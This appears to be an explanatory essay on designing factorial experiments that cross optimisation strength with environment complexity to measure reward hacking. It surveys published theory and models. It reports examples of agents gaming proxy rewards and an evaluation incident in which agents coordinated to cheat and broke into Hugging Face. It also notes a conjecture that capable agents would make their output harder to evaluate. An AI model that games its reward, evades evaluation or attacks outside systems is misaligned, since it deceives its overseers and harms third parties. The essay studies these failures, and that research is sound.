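# Factorial experiments crossing optimisation strength with environment complexity

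## The claim to be tested and the experiment that would test it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever produced more reward. The reward usually stands in for something the designer cannot measure directly, so an agent can sometimes collect it without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

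A common argument in AI safety is that reward hacking gets worse when a strong training process meets a complex environment, because a complex environment contains more unintended ways to score well. Since this claim is about two factors acting together, the direct test is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the levels of two or more factors. The experiment would vary optimisation strength and environment complexity while keeping the quality of the reward constant. No one appears to have published a complete experiment of this kind.

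### A boat race

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning systems that surprised their builders. The researchers who trained the agent used the in-game score as its reward, assuming that a good score meant a good race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

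The game score is the proxy reward, the score that training increases. The designers wanted a boat that finishes ahead of the others. A score for that, such as finishing position, would be the true reward, which is used for evaluation and not for training. Reward quality is how closely the proxy tracks the true reward, by some stated measure. An intended solution gets high proxy reward and high true reward, as a fast, clean race would if the game gave it a high score. An exploit, such as the lagoon loop, gets high proxy reward without doing what the designers want. Reward hacking means using an exploit, and the hack rate is the share of runs or episodes in which this happens.

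Some definitions are stricter. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation systematically moving a system towards outputs that maximise the proxy while the true objective suffers. This describes a trend over training. The looser definition has the advantage that an experimenter can apply it to single episodes and count those that meet it.

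The first factor, optimisation strength, is how hard a training or search process pushes the proxy reward up. Ways to increase it include more training steps, more samples to choose from, and weaker regularisation (the penalties that hold an agent near its starting behaviour). The second factor, environment complexity, is how many distinct states, actions, tools, objects and interactions the environment offers the agent.

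Dharna and colleagues stress that the lagoon is part of the environment. They think the agent likely would not have learned to circle forever on a track without a lagoon, or with the targets laid out slightly differently. This is a judgement they did not test by rebuilding the track, though it is hard to disagree with. Another of their cases comes close to a natural comparison. In a combat benchmark based on the game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy health and shields. One faction in the game has shields that grow back, and against it the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again, repeatedly. Agents cannot exploit the same reward this way against units whose shields do not grow back.

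A third agent, playing Pokemon Red with a reward for seeing new screens, stopped in the starting town and watched the animated water and flowers. Dharna and colleagues say this required a reward for novelty, random animation in the environment, and an agent that observed raw pixels, but they do not list optimisation strength. None of these anecdotes includes a comparison run with weaker training, so they support the idea that the environment matters but do not show whether it matters more when training is stronger.

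### Where the complexity argument comes from

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made what is probably the most cited version of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They expect reward hacking "to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". They argue that the probability that a viable hack exists rises greatly with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies, just as the probability of a bug rises greatly with the complexity of a program.

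"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no messes, it may disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. If the reward is for cleaning up messes, it may make new ones to clean. Several of these tricks depend on the surroundings. For example, the robot cannot cover a mess unless something opaque is within reach. Any object in the office could make such a trick possible, so the more objects there are, the more likely it is that at least one will let the robot earn reward without doing the job as intended.

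The analogy is incomplete, because a bug exists in a program whether or not anyone triggers it, but an exploit does no harm until training finds it. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point when they say that only fairly sophisticated agents may be capable of the dangerous kinds of reward hacking. Sophistication is not quite the same as optimisation strength, since a small agent can train for a very long time, but their remark does suggest that reward hacking depends on more than the complexity of the environment.

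In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) replied on the website Edge.org to *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation in which the technologist Jaron Lanier (2014) dismissed fears of dangerous machines as mythology. Russell writes that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

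An optimiser tends to push neglected variables to extreme values, rather than arbitrary ones, because they usually compete with the variables in its objective for something. Without any such connection, it would have no reason to move them. Suppose a delivery robot has ten units of effort to divide between speed and care, and its objective mentions only speed. The best plan by that objective puts all ten units into speed. A less thorough optimiser might put in eight and leave two for care, so the strength of the optimisation affects how extreme the values become. The number of neglected variables, *n* − *k*, depends on how much the world contains that the objective leaves out. Russell's sentence therefore involves both optimisation strength and environment complexity, although he does not say how they combine.

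Not everyone accepts this claim. An Alignment Forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, grants that extremes are likely when a system maximises a variable and so drives it to unusual values, but finds this less obvious when the system only has to bring its variables to plausible values. This fits the complexity argument, since it makes the danger depend on how strongly the system optimises. *AGI is likely to be cautious* is harder to reconcile with that argument. It objects that extreme values are likely only if the environment is perfectly known, which in reality it never is. A more complex environment is presumably harder to know, so if the objection is right, complexity could make a strong optimiser more cautious, and the two factors would partly cancel instead of reinforcing each other.

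A recent version of the argument replaces the analogy with a count. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent with *T* tools. Each tool brings at least one dimension of quality (does the agent use it correctly?), and some fraction α of the pairs of tools bring at least one more (does the output of one suit the other as input?). The number of quality dimensions is then at least

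*N*(*T*) = *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the number of tools. Checking each dimension costs something. Unless the budget for evaluation also grows with the square of *T*, the share of quality that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. To put invented numbers on it: with α at one half and one check per tool, five tools give 5 checks for at least 10 dimensions, and twenty tools give 20 checks for at least 115. Coverage falls from at most a half to at most about 17 percent.

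The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on α staying constant as tools are added. That is open to doubt, because a new tool may interact with only three or four existing ones, in which case the number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools. Wang and Huang make the testable prediction that the same base model, given a larger set of tools, should lose more quality on the dimensions that nobody evaluates. They leave the test to future work. It would vary only the tools, but in their model the reward also covers less as tools are added, which makes it hard to change the environment alone.

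### Three claims that travel as one

It is easy to read all this and come away with a single impression, that strong optimisation in complex environments is dangerous. There are three separate claims inside it:

1. Stronger optimisation raises the hack rate.
2. A more complex environment raises the hack rate.
3. Each makes the other worse: strengthening the optimisation adds more hacking in a complex environment than in a simple one.

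*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind blog post, states the claim about strength clearly. When a designer has specified a task slightly wrongly, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. One of the post's examples does not fit this pattern. An agent in a Lego-stacking task was meant to put a red block on top of a blue one, and it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. Strength matters most for exploits that are hard to find, but flipping is easier than stacking, so a weak optimiser could find this exploit before it managed the intended solution.

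Krakovna and colleagues also support the claim about complexity, but with a different argument from the software analogy. They argue that when a task becomes too complex for anyone to consider every detail, researchers are more likely to build false assumptions into its specification.

The claim that each factor makes the other worse is usually stated loosely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that reducing a rich objective to a single score does not by itself prove that hacking must occur, since a single score can rank the outcomes of a particular task correctly. The paper's concern is that the score may have missing or wrong information that an optimiser can exploit, and that an error that is rare before optimisation may become common after it. Wang, Tian and colleagues likewise say that reward hacking arises from an interaction between a compressed objective,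 the amplifying effect of optimisation, and the mutual adaptation of the agent and its evaluator. They use "interaction" to mean that several forces work together. In the narrower statistical sense, an interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other, so two factors can both contribute heavily to hacking while the interaction between them is zero.

If the two effects add, reducing either factor lowers hacking by the same amount whatever the level of the other. If they interact as the complexity argument suggests, a laboratory could optimise hard in a narrow environment, or lightly in a rich one, at modest risk, and should focus its precautions on hard optimisation in rich environments.

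### Two factors, four cells

A researcher can test the claim about strength in one environment by training some agents longer than others and counting hacks. To test the claim about complexity, the researcher can use one training procedure in several environments. Only the interaction between strength and complexity requires a crossed design. The smallest such design has two levels of each factor, which gives four combinations, called cells. The hack rates in this table are invented for illustration.

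| | Simple environment | Complex environment | Effect of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak optimisation | 5% | 10% | +5 points |
| Strong optimisation | 15% | 50% | +35 points |
| Effect of strength | +10 points | +40 points | |

The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the levels of the other. For strength that is the average of 10 and 40, or 25 points. For complexity it is the average of 5 and 35, or 20 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of strength, 40 − 10 = 30 points, which statisticians call a difference of differences. Working from the effects of complexity gives the same answer, 35 − 5 = 30, as it must, because both are rearrangements of one sum over the four cells:

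interaction = (strong, complex) − (weak, complex) − (strong, simple) + (weak, simple) = 50 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 30.

With an interaction this large, the main effects are poor summaries. The main effect of strength is 25 points, which is far too high for the simple environment and far too low for the complex one.

Suppose a researcher varies one factor at a time. With weak optimisation in the simple environment, she finds a hack rate of 5 percent. She strengthens the optimisation and finds 15 percent, then returns to weak optimisation, enlarges the environment, and finds 10 percent. Both changes raised the hack rate, so she has evidence for the first two claims. But she has never run strong optimisation in the complex environment. If the effects add, the hack rate there would be 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 percent. It could also be 50 percent, as in the table, or 12 percent, if a complex environment makes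 exploits harder to find. Her three measurements are consistent with all of these, and more runs in the same three cells would only make those measurements more precise.

Many studies start from the opposite corner of the table, with the full system, and remove one thing at a time. This gives a lower bound on the interaction but may not settle its sign. In the table's invented numbers, the hack rate is 50 percent with strong optimisation in the complex environment, and it falls to 10 percent with weaker optimisation or 15 percent with a simpler environment. The cell with both changes is missing, but a hack rate cannot fall below zero, so the interaction is at least 50 − 10 − 15 = 25 points. This bound shows that the interaction is positive only because each change lowers the rate so much. Had the two reduced rates been 30 and 35 percent, the lower bound would be −15 points, and the interaction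 could be positive or negative.

Studying properties one at a time is still a natural way to begin, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does. It reports hack rates for five language models in text-based games, with separate experiments on task difficulty, prompt wording, memory that persists between games, and how the prompt describes an opponent. The hack rate rose with task difficulty for most models and environments, and instructions to be law-abiding lowered it but did not eliminate it. Separate results like these do not show whether, for example, difficulty affects the hack rate more when an agent has persistent memory.

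The same gap is worse in incidents outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces a sequence that began on 8 July with a message board and a wide range of projects to find ways of cheating, and reached the attack on 11 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Both factors were high by any reasonable reading, since the agents were capable and heavily trained, and their environment included other agents, a message board and a route to real outside systems. But nobody was varying either factor. The incident fills only the cell of the table for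 strong optimisation in a complex environment, and no one can work out from that cell alone how much of the cause to assign to the optimisation, to the environment, and to the two together.

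## What interaction the complexity argument predicts

According to the complexity argument, an environment contains more exploits as it grows. The argument's usual form doesn't specify how this increase combines with stronger training, so it gives no definite prediction for the four cells. The simplest rule for combining them treats training as a search that tries strategies until one scores well.

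### Training as repeated search

Suppose a training run makes *n* separate tries, and each try has the same probability *p* of landing on an exploit. Stronger optimisation means more tries. A more complex environment, if the argument is right, means a higher *p*. A single try misses with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that the run finds an exploit is

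*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In this example, weak optimisation means 10 tries and strong optimisation means 1,000, while *p* is 0.0001 in the simple environment and 0.001 in the complex one. These values are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Simple environment (*p* = 0.0001) | Complex environment (*p* = 0.001) | Effect of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tries | 0.1% | 1.0% | +0.9 points |
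| 1,000 tries | 9.5% | 63.2% | +53.7 points |

The interaction is 53.7 − 0.9, or about 53 points, even though the formula contains no special link between the two factors. While exploits are rare, *P* is close to *n* times *p*, and multiplying that product by ten adds much more when it is already sizeable. So the complexity argument predicts an interaction in the direction its supporters expect, assuming only that the search can try many times.

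The pattern cannot continue forever, because a hack rate cannot exceed 100 percent. In this example, the gap between the two environments peaks at roughly 70 points at about 2,560 tries, then closes. At 100,000 tries, both rates are practically 100 percent. A researcher who compared 1,000 tries with 100,000 would therefore report an interaction of about −54 points, even though the same process gave +53 in the table.

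### Why the prediction has to name its scale

Hack rates can be compared as ratios instead of in percentage points. In the table, complexity multiplies the hack rate by almost 10 when optimisation is weak and by about 6.6 when it is strong. Measured this way, complexity has a smaller effect under strong optimisation.

On a third scale the interaction disappears. Statisticians call it the complementary log-log scale, and it replaces each rate *P* with ln(−ln(1 − *P*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the search model 1 − *P* equals (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Taking the logarithm gives *n* ln(1 − *p*), and reversing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

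ln(−ln(1 − *P*)) = ln *n* + ln(−ln(1 − *p*)).

One term depends only on the number of tries and the other only on the environment, so the two effects add and the interaction is exactly zero. The table's cells become −6.9 and −4.6 for weak optimisation and −2.3 and 0.0 for strong optimisation, so complexity adds 2.3 in both rows.

The same four numbers therefore show a positive, a negative or a zero interaction, depending on the scale. Percentage points are better for deciding where to spend money on precautions, because each extra hacked episode is an extra harm. The complementary log-log scale is better for testing whether complexity changes the way training finds exploits, because any interaction on that scale is a sign of something more than repeated independent search. No experiment can contradict a claim that strength and complexity "interact" unless the claim specifies a scale.

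In practice, the probability of a bad outcome will vary between tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula, in which the chance of at least one bad outcome is one minus the product of each try's chance of avoiding it. Their tries are queries to a language model, and they note that low probabilities can compound into a serious risk even when no single query is likely to cause trouble.

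Averaging over unequal environments causes a further problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies language models that attempt the same problems many times. For any single problem, the probability that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over 128 mathematics problems, this probability shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because some problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Exploits that differ in how hard they are to find should behave similarly. If complex environments differ from each other more than simple ones do, their pooled hack rate will climb more slowly with training. On the complementary log-log scale, this looks like a negative interaction, even though no individual environment has one.

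### Complexity also adds harmless strategies

So far the argument has treated a complex environment simply as one with a higher *p*, and this is its most doubtful part. A larger environment may contain more exploits, but it also contains more of everything else. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses, which normally rises with how much it cleans. The robot can cheat by pouring bleach down the drain. A bare storeroom may have no drain. A large kitchen almost certainly has one, along with many cupboards and appliances that could occupy the robot instead. The kitchen is therefore more likely to contain the exploit, but a robot trying things at random is less likely to find it in any given attempt.

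This dilution needs two numbers for each kind of environment: the share *s* that contain an exploit at all, and the probability *p* of finding it on each try where it exists. The hack rate is then

*s* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose that 20 percent of simple environments contain an exploit, which each try finds with probability *p* = 0.01, as if it were one strategy among a hundred. Suppose also that 90 percent of complex environments contain one, with *p* = 0.001, as if it were one among a thousand. With 10 tries, the hack rate is about 1.9 percent in the simple environments and 0.9 percent in the complex ones. With 10,000 tries, it is about 20 percent and 90 percent. Complexity therefore lowers the hack rate by about 1 percentage point when optimisation is weak and raises it by about 70 when optimisation is strong. The effect reverses at about 220 tries.

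Changing the scale cannot remove this kind of interaction, because every scale in normal use keeps the order of the rates. The simple environments still have the higher rates at 10 tries, and the complex ones still have the higher rates at 10,000. A change of sign is therefore much better evidence than a gap that only widens, and it is the most distinctive result the complexity argument could predict.

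In the example, when training is weak (*n* is small), the hack rate is close to *n* × *s* × *p*, so it depends on both whether exploits exist and how easy they are to find. When training is strong (*n* is very large), the rate approaches *s* alone. Amodei and colleagues argue that a viable hack is more likely to exist in a complicated system, which is a claim about *s*. An experiment that trained its agents only briefly could therefore find less hacking in complex environments without contradicting that claim.

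Dilution need not dominate, even under weak training. If a larger environment adds exploits and harmless strategies in the same proportion, *p* stays the same. The search model also treats training as random draws, which leaves out two effects of learning. An agent that gets a little reward near an exploit will shift towards it, making later tries more likely to succeed, and an agent that finds the intended solution early may stop exploring. Either effect could change the size of the interaction. But there is no general reason to expect them to cancel the dilution, so the complexity argument needs evidence about *p* as well as *s*.

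### Hackable rewards and hacked rewards

Some theoretical work addresses whether exploits exist. A policy specifies, for each state, either the action an agent takes or the probability of each action. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable.

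Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point of true reward. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, because neglecting the kitchen never loses more true reward than cleaning one of the other rooms gains. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

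Whether rewards are hackable depends on which policies are available. If the robot in the example has a battery that lasts for only one room, it can clean the attic, the bedroom, the kitchen or nothing. The attic-only proxy then never ranks a worse choice above a better one, because all three rooms are worth the same. The rewards are now unhackable, although they are the same as before. A larger battery adds policies and makes the rewards hackable again. More generally, adding policies can create a reversal but can never remove an existing one. This is the soundest part of the complexity argument, at least where a bigger environment adds options without changing the value of the old ones.

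Adding a room changes the quality of the reward as well as the environment. If the house gains a study, also worth one point, and the proxy still rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, then cleaning the kitchen and study earns more true reward than cleaning the attic but less proxy reward. The old proxy has become hackable, but it also now omits one more room that counts towards the true reward.

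The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a problem for anyone who bases the complexity argument on hackability. If the robot can randomise, so that the set of policies includes every way of assigning probabilities to actions, then any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This holds in every finite environment with at least two actions, however small.

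This follows from the geometry of expected reward. A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward function, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour increases one and decreases the other, and a set of policies that allows small changes in every direction includes it. Even the safe-looking proxy for the attic and bedroom fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time gets a lower proxy reward, 0.4, but a higher true reward, 1.4.

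Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because it still allows small changes in every direction. By this yes-or-no standard, a tiny environment is therefore already about as hackable as a huge one. The complexity argument has to be about something that comes in degrees, such as how often training finds an exploit or how much harm the exploit does.

Unhackability is easier to achieve over a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but does not rank all the policies the same way as the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the proof. The result fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line, which is always true of a set of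 two policies. In that case, a proxy that prefers one policy either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The correction is minor, but such small sets do matter in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, namely the best policy for that reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker than one over everything an agent might do during training.

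Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a reversal anywhere in the set of policies is enough, whether or not training would ever reach it. The definition is also symmetric between the two rewards, so a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward counts towards hackability just as an exploit does. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so nobody should worry that its reward gives no credit for doing so. They suggest that later work weight each reversal by the probability that optimisation would encounter it. In the search model, this would add *p* to a theory that so far covers only *s*.

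*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability in a way that allows both factors to matter more. It requires the proxy and the true reward to correlate only in the situations that a base policy visits, and elsewhere they may diverge by any amount. The proxy counts as hackable if an optimal policy for it has a true reward below a threshold. A larger environment plausibly contains more situations that the base policy rarely visits, and stronger optimisation takes the agent further from the base policy. Neither factor matters much without the other, which seems close to what people mean when they say that strong optimisation is dangerous in complex environments.

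### A model with an interaction in it

Wang and Huang come closest to stating the interaction as a theorem. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a worker with several duties neglects those that the employer cannot measure. Their first four axioms are that quality has *N* ≥ 2 dimensions, that the evaluation covers only *K* < *N* of them, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that its total effort is limited to a budget *B*. The fifth is that *N* grows with the square of the number of tools.

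The agent then divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. Let *w* be the value of a dimension to the designer and *r* the weight that the evaluation gives it. The agent's effective weight is

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and

(1 − λ)*w* for a dimension that it does not.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the evaluation signal influences the agent. When λ is near 0, the agent works almost as the designer would wish. When it is near 1, the agent ignores nearly everything the evaluation leaves out. Assuming diminishing returns to effort, Wang and Huang conclude that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a dimension the evaluation doesn't cover, and that the overall result falls short of the best possible.

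They write κ for the uncovered share of dimensions, (*N* − *K*)/*N*. Unless evaluation keeps pace with the number of dimensions, κ approaches 1, so they say distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed κ. They also claim that a larger κ makes an increase in λ more harmful, and vice versa. This is a statistical interaction between continuous quantities. They give an intuition for the claim but no proof.

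One special case is easy to solve by hand. The solution and the numbers that follow are not in Wang and Huang's paper. Assume that quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and that every *w* and every *r* equals 1. Covered dimensions then have an effective weight of 1, and uncovered dimensions have 1 − λ. With square-root returns, the best plan spends effort in proportion to the square of each weight. Adding up the resulting quality, and dividing by what an ideal agent would achieve with the same budget, gives

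relative welfare = (1 − κλ) / √(1 − κ(2λ − λ²)).

The loss is one minus this ratio.

| | 20% of dimensions uncovered (κ = 0.2) | 80% uncovered (κ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pull (λ = 0.2) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Strong pull (λ = 0.9) | 8% | 39% |

Leaving more dimensions uncovered loses almost no points when optimisation is weak and about 30 points when it is strong. Over this range the interaction is positive and large, as Wang and Huang say.

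The loss peaks at κ = 1/(2 − λ) and then shrinks, reaching zero at κ = 1. For λ = 0.9, it peaks at about 42 percent when κ = 0.91 and falls to about 23 percent by κ = 0.99. The loss shrinks because an evaluation distorts effort by making some dimensions more attractive than others. If the evaluation covers very few dimensions, it can draw effort only into those few, where returns soon diminish, and if it covers none, it cannot distort effort at all. Between κ = 0.8 and κ = 0.99 the interaction is about −15 points, so the claimed complementarity fails there too.

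Wang and Huang's argument that more tools must mean more distortion relies on distortion always growing with κ. They attribute this to their first proposition, but the proposition doesn't state it, and the square-root case satisfies the proposition's axioms. Their conclusion can be recovered by assuming instead that the reward's total weight stays fixed, like a score out of 100, so that covering fewer dimensions puts more weight on each. Then *r* = *N*/*K*, and relative welfare becomes 1/√(1 + λ²κ/(1 − κ)), which falls steadily as κ rises. For λ = 0.9, the loss is 51 percent at κ = 0.8 and 89 percent at κ = 0.99. So whether distortion keeps growing depends on how the reward weights change when coverage shrinks, which the axioms don't specify.

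λ is only a stand-in for optimisation strength here. Wang and Huang call it the "alignment gap" and propose to estimate it by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. More training on the proxy reward might well raise λ, but this is an assumption that would have to be checked by measurement. The effort budget *B* is no better a stand-in. In the square-root case it multiplies the achieved and the ideal welfare by the same amount and cancels out of the ratio, so a more capable agent loses the same share of welfare. Wang and Huang conjecture, but do not prove, that above some level of capability an agent would start spending effort on making its output harder to evaluate. If so, optimisation strength would reduce coverage directly.

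For an experiment that holds reward quality constant, the model's most important feature is that tools affect relative welfare only through κ. If tools are added while the uncovered share stays fixed, both versions of the formula give the same loss as before at every λ. In this model, complexity is dangerous because evaluation fails to keep pace with it, so a perfectly controlled experiment should find no interaction. In the search model, an interaction can remain, because a new object can bring an exploit within reach even when the reward tracks the designer's wishes as well on average as it did before. The experiment can therefore test between the two models.

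### When variety makes an agent safer

Research on goal misgeneralisation also gives good reasons to think that a richer environment can reduce the risk. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and running to the right had produced the same reward in every training level, so training could not distinguish the two goals. When the coin was randomly placed in just 2 percent of the training levels,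 agents pursued it far more reliably.

Varying the one thing that the agent had confused with its goal helped. This doesn't support variety in general, because CoinRun already generates its levels automatically, with different obstacles and enemies each time, and that did nothing to prevent the failure. In a related maze game, the agent was meant to find a piece of cheese, which was placed somewhere in the upper right during training. Enlarging the region where the cheese could appear helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

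Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions for the failure. Without one, an agent tends to memorise sequences of moves rather than learn a general skill that it could apply to the wrong goal. They also write that "complex environments are rife with proxies", meaning easier goals that happen to correlate with the intended one. Their work supports both sides, because complexity introduces misleading correlations while the right kind of variety breaks them.

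Later work is consistent with this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. Because monsters were nearly always around in training, the agent learned to value shields even when there were no monsters. Another agent, whose training included situations without monsters, behaved as intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

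*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) adds optimisation strength to the same problem. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an accidental one call for different behaviour. If returns run from 0 to 1, an agent that always follows the accidental goal falls at most α short of the best possible average return, since it goes wrong only in those levels. If training reliably gets within ε of the best possible return but no closer, and α is no larger than ε, it may settle on the accidental goal, because an agent following that goal is already within ε of the best return.

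Stronger optimisation means a smaller ε. If α is zero, no amount of optimisation helps, because both goals give the same return in every level. If α is 1 percent and the wrong goal loses half the return in the levels where the goals differ, the overall loss is half a percent. That is within the tolerance of a training process with ε = 0.02 but not of one with ε = 0.001. Stronger optimisation therefore lowers the rate of bad outcomes in the varied environment but not in the uniform one, so the interaction has the opposite sign to the one the complexity argument predicts.

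The experiments support the part about variety better than the part about strength. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds and set α at values from 0.001 to 10 percent. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10 percent in two of the worlds and about 1 percent in the third. The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun would therefore not have been enough in the first two worlds. Training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust in the third world, so in practice a longer run may not reduce ε by much.

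Training worked better with methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score and use those levels more often. In one maze game, these methods worked with α at 1 percent, where ordinary training failed. But in the most complex of the three games, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best achievable score from experience. Its estimates were poor because high scores were rare in the levels that mattered. Richer environments may supply the corrective examples but also make them harder to identify during training.

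How much of this carries over to reward hacking depends on whether the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the two goals, an assumption Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. In CoinRun, moving the coin helps because running to the wall then earns nothing. An exploit in the sense of the complexity argument earns a high reward wherever it works, so more levels of the same kind only give the agent more practice at it.

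Variety could still help against an exploit that works in only a few places. Suppose the boat-racing agent is trained on twenty tracks, one of which has a lagoon with targets that reappear. Going round in circles would fail on the other nineteen, so a lightly trained agent would probably learn to race everywhere. A heavily trained agent could instead learn to recognise the lagoon, circle there, and race on the other tracks. That policy gets the highest score, but only strong optimisation is likely to find it.

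## Varying optimisation strength and environment complexity independently

In the search model, an experimenter can raise the number of tries without changing anything else. In real training, researchers strengthen optimisation by training longer, drawing more samples, loosening a penalty or using a larger model, but each of these changes other things as well. Enlarging an environment also changes several things at once, including how much a given amount of training achieves.

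### Controls for optimisation strength

The most obvious way to vary optimisation strength is to change the number of training steps. The model, the reward and the environment stay the same while the agent gathers more experience. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model, a network that scores text, replaced human judges and supplied the true reward. Smaller reward models, trained to imitate the large one, supplied the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues measured how far training had moved a model by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

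Without any penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of training roughly quadrupled it. Many recipes also lower the learning rate gradually until the planned end of training. With such a schedule, a checkpoint from halfway through a long run has had a higher learning rate than a run planned to end at that step. Checkpoints from one run also share its chance discoveries, so an experimenter cannot count them as independent runs.

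Best-of-*n* sampling needs no training at all. The model produces *n* outputs and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This is the search model put into practice, provided that the exploit outscores everything else. The usual formula for the resulting KL divergence is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

In a short derivation, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) replaces each output's reward with its rank *u*, a number between 0 and 1. For a single output, every rank is equally likely, so the density is 1. For the best of *n* outputs, the density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, because the other *n* − 1 must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) under this density. The ln *n* part is constant, and the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, which gives the formula above.

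Because of the logarithm, increasing *n* adds little optimisation strength once *n* is large. Gao and colleagues went from 1,000 samples to 60,000, which raised the strength only from about 6 nats to about 10. They could also estimate the scores for every smaller *n* from one pool of samples, which gives an experimenter many levels of strength with little extra computation. However, best-of-*n* cannot build on what earlier samples found. If an exploit needs twenty unusual actions in a row, it is as unlikely in the thousandth sample as in the first, whereas reinforcement learning can reward the first few actions and make the rest more likely.

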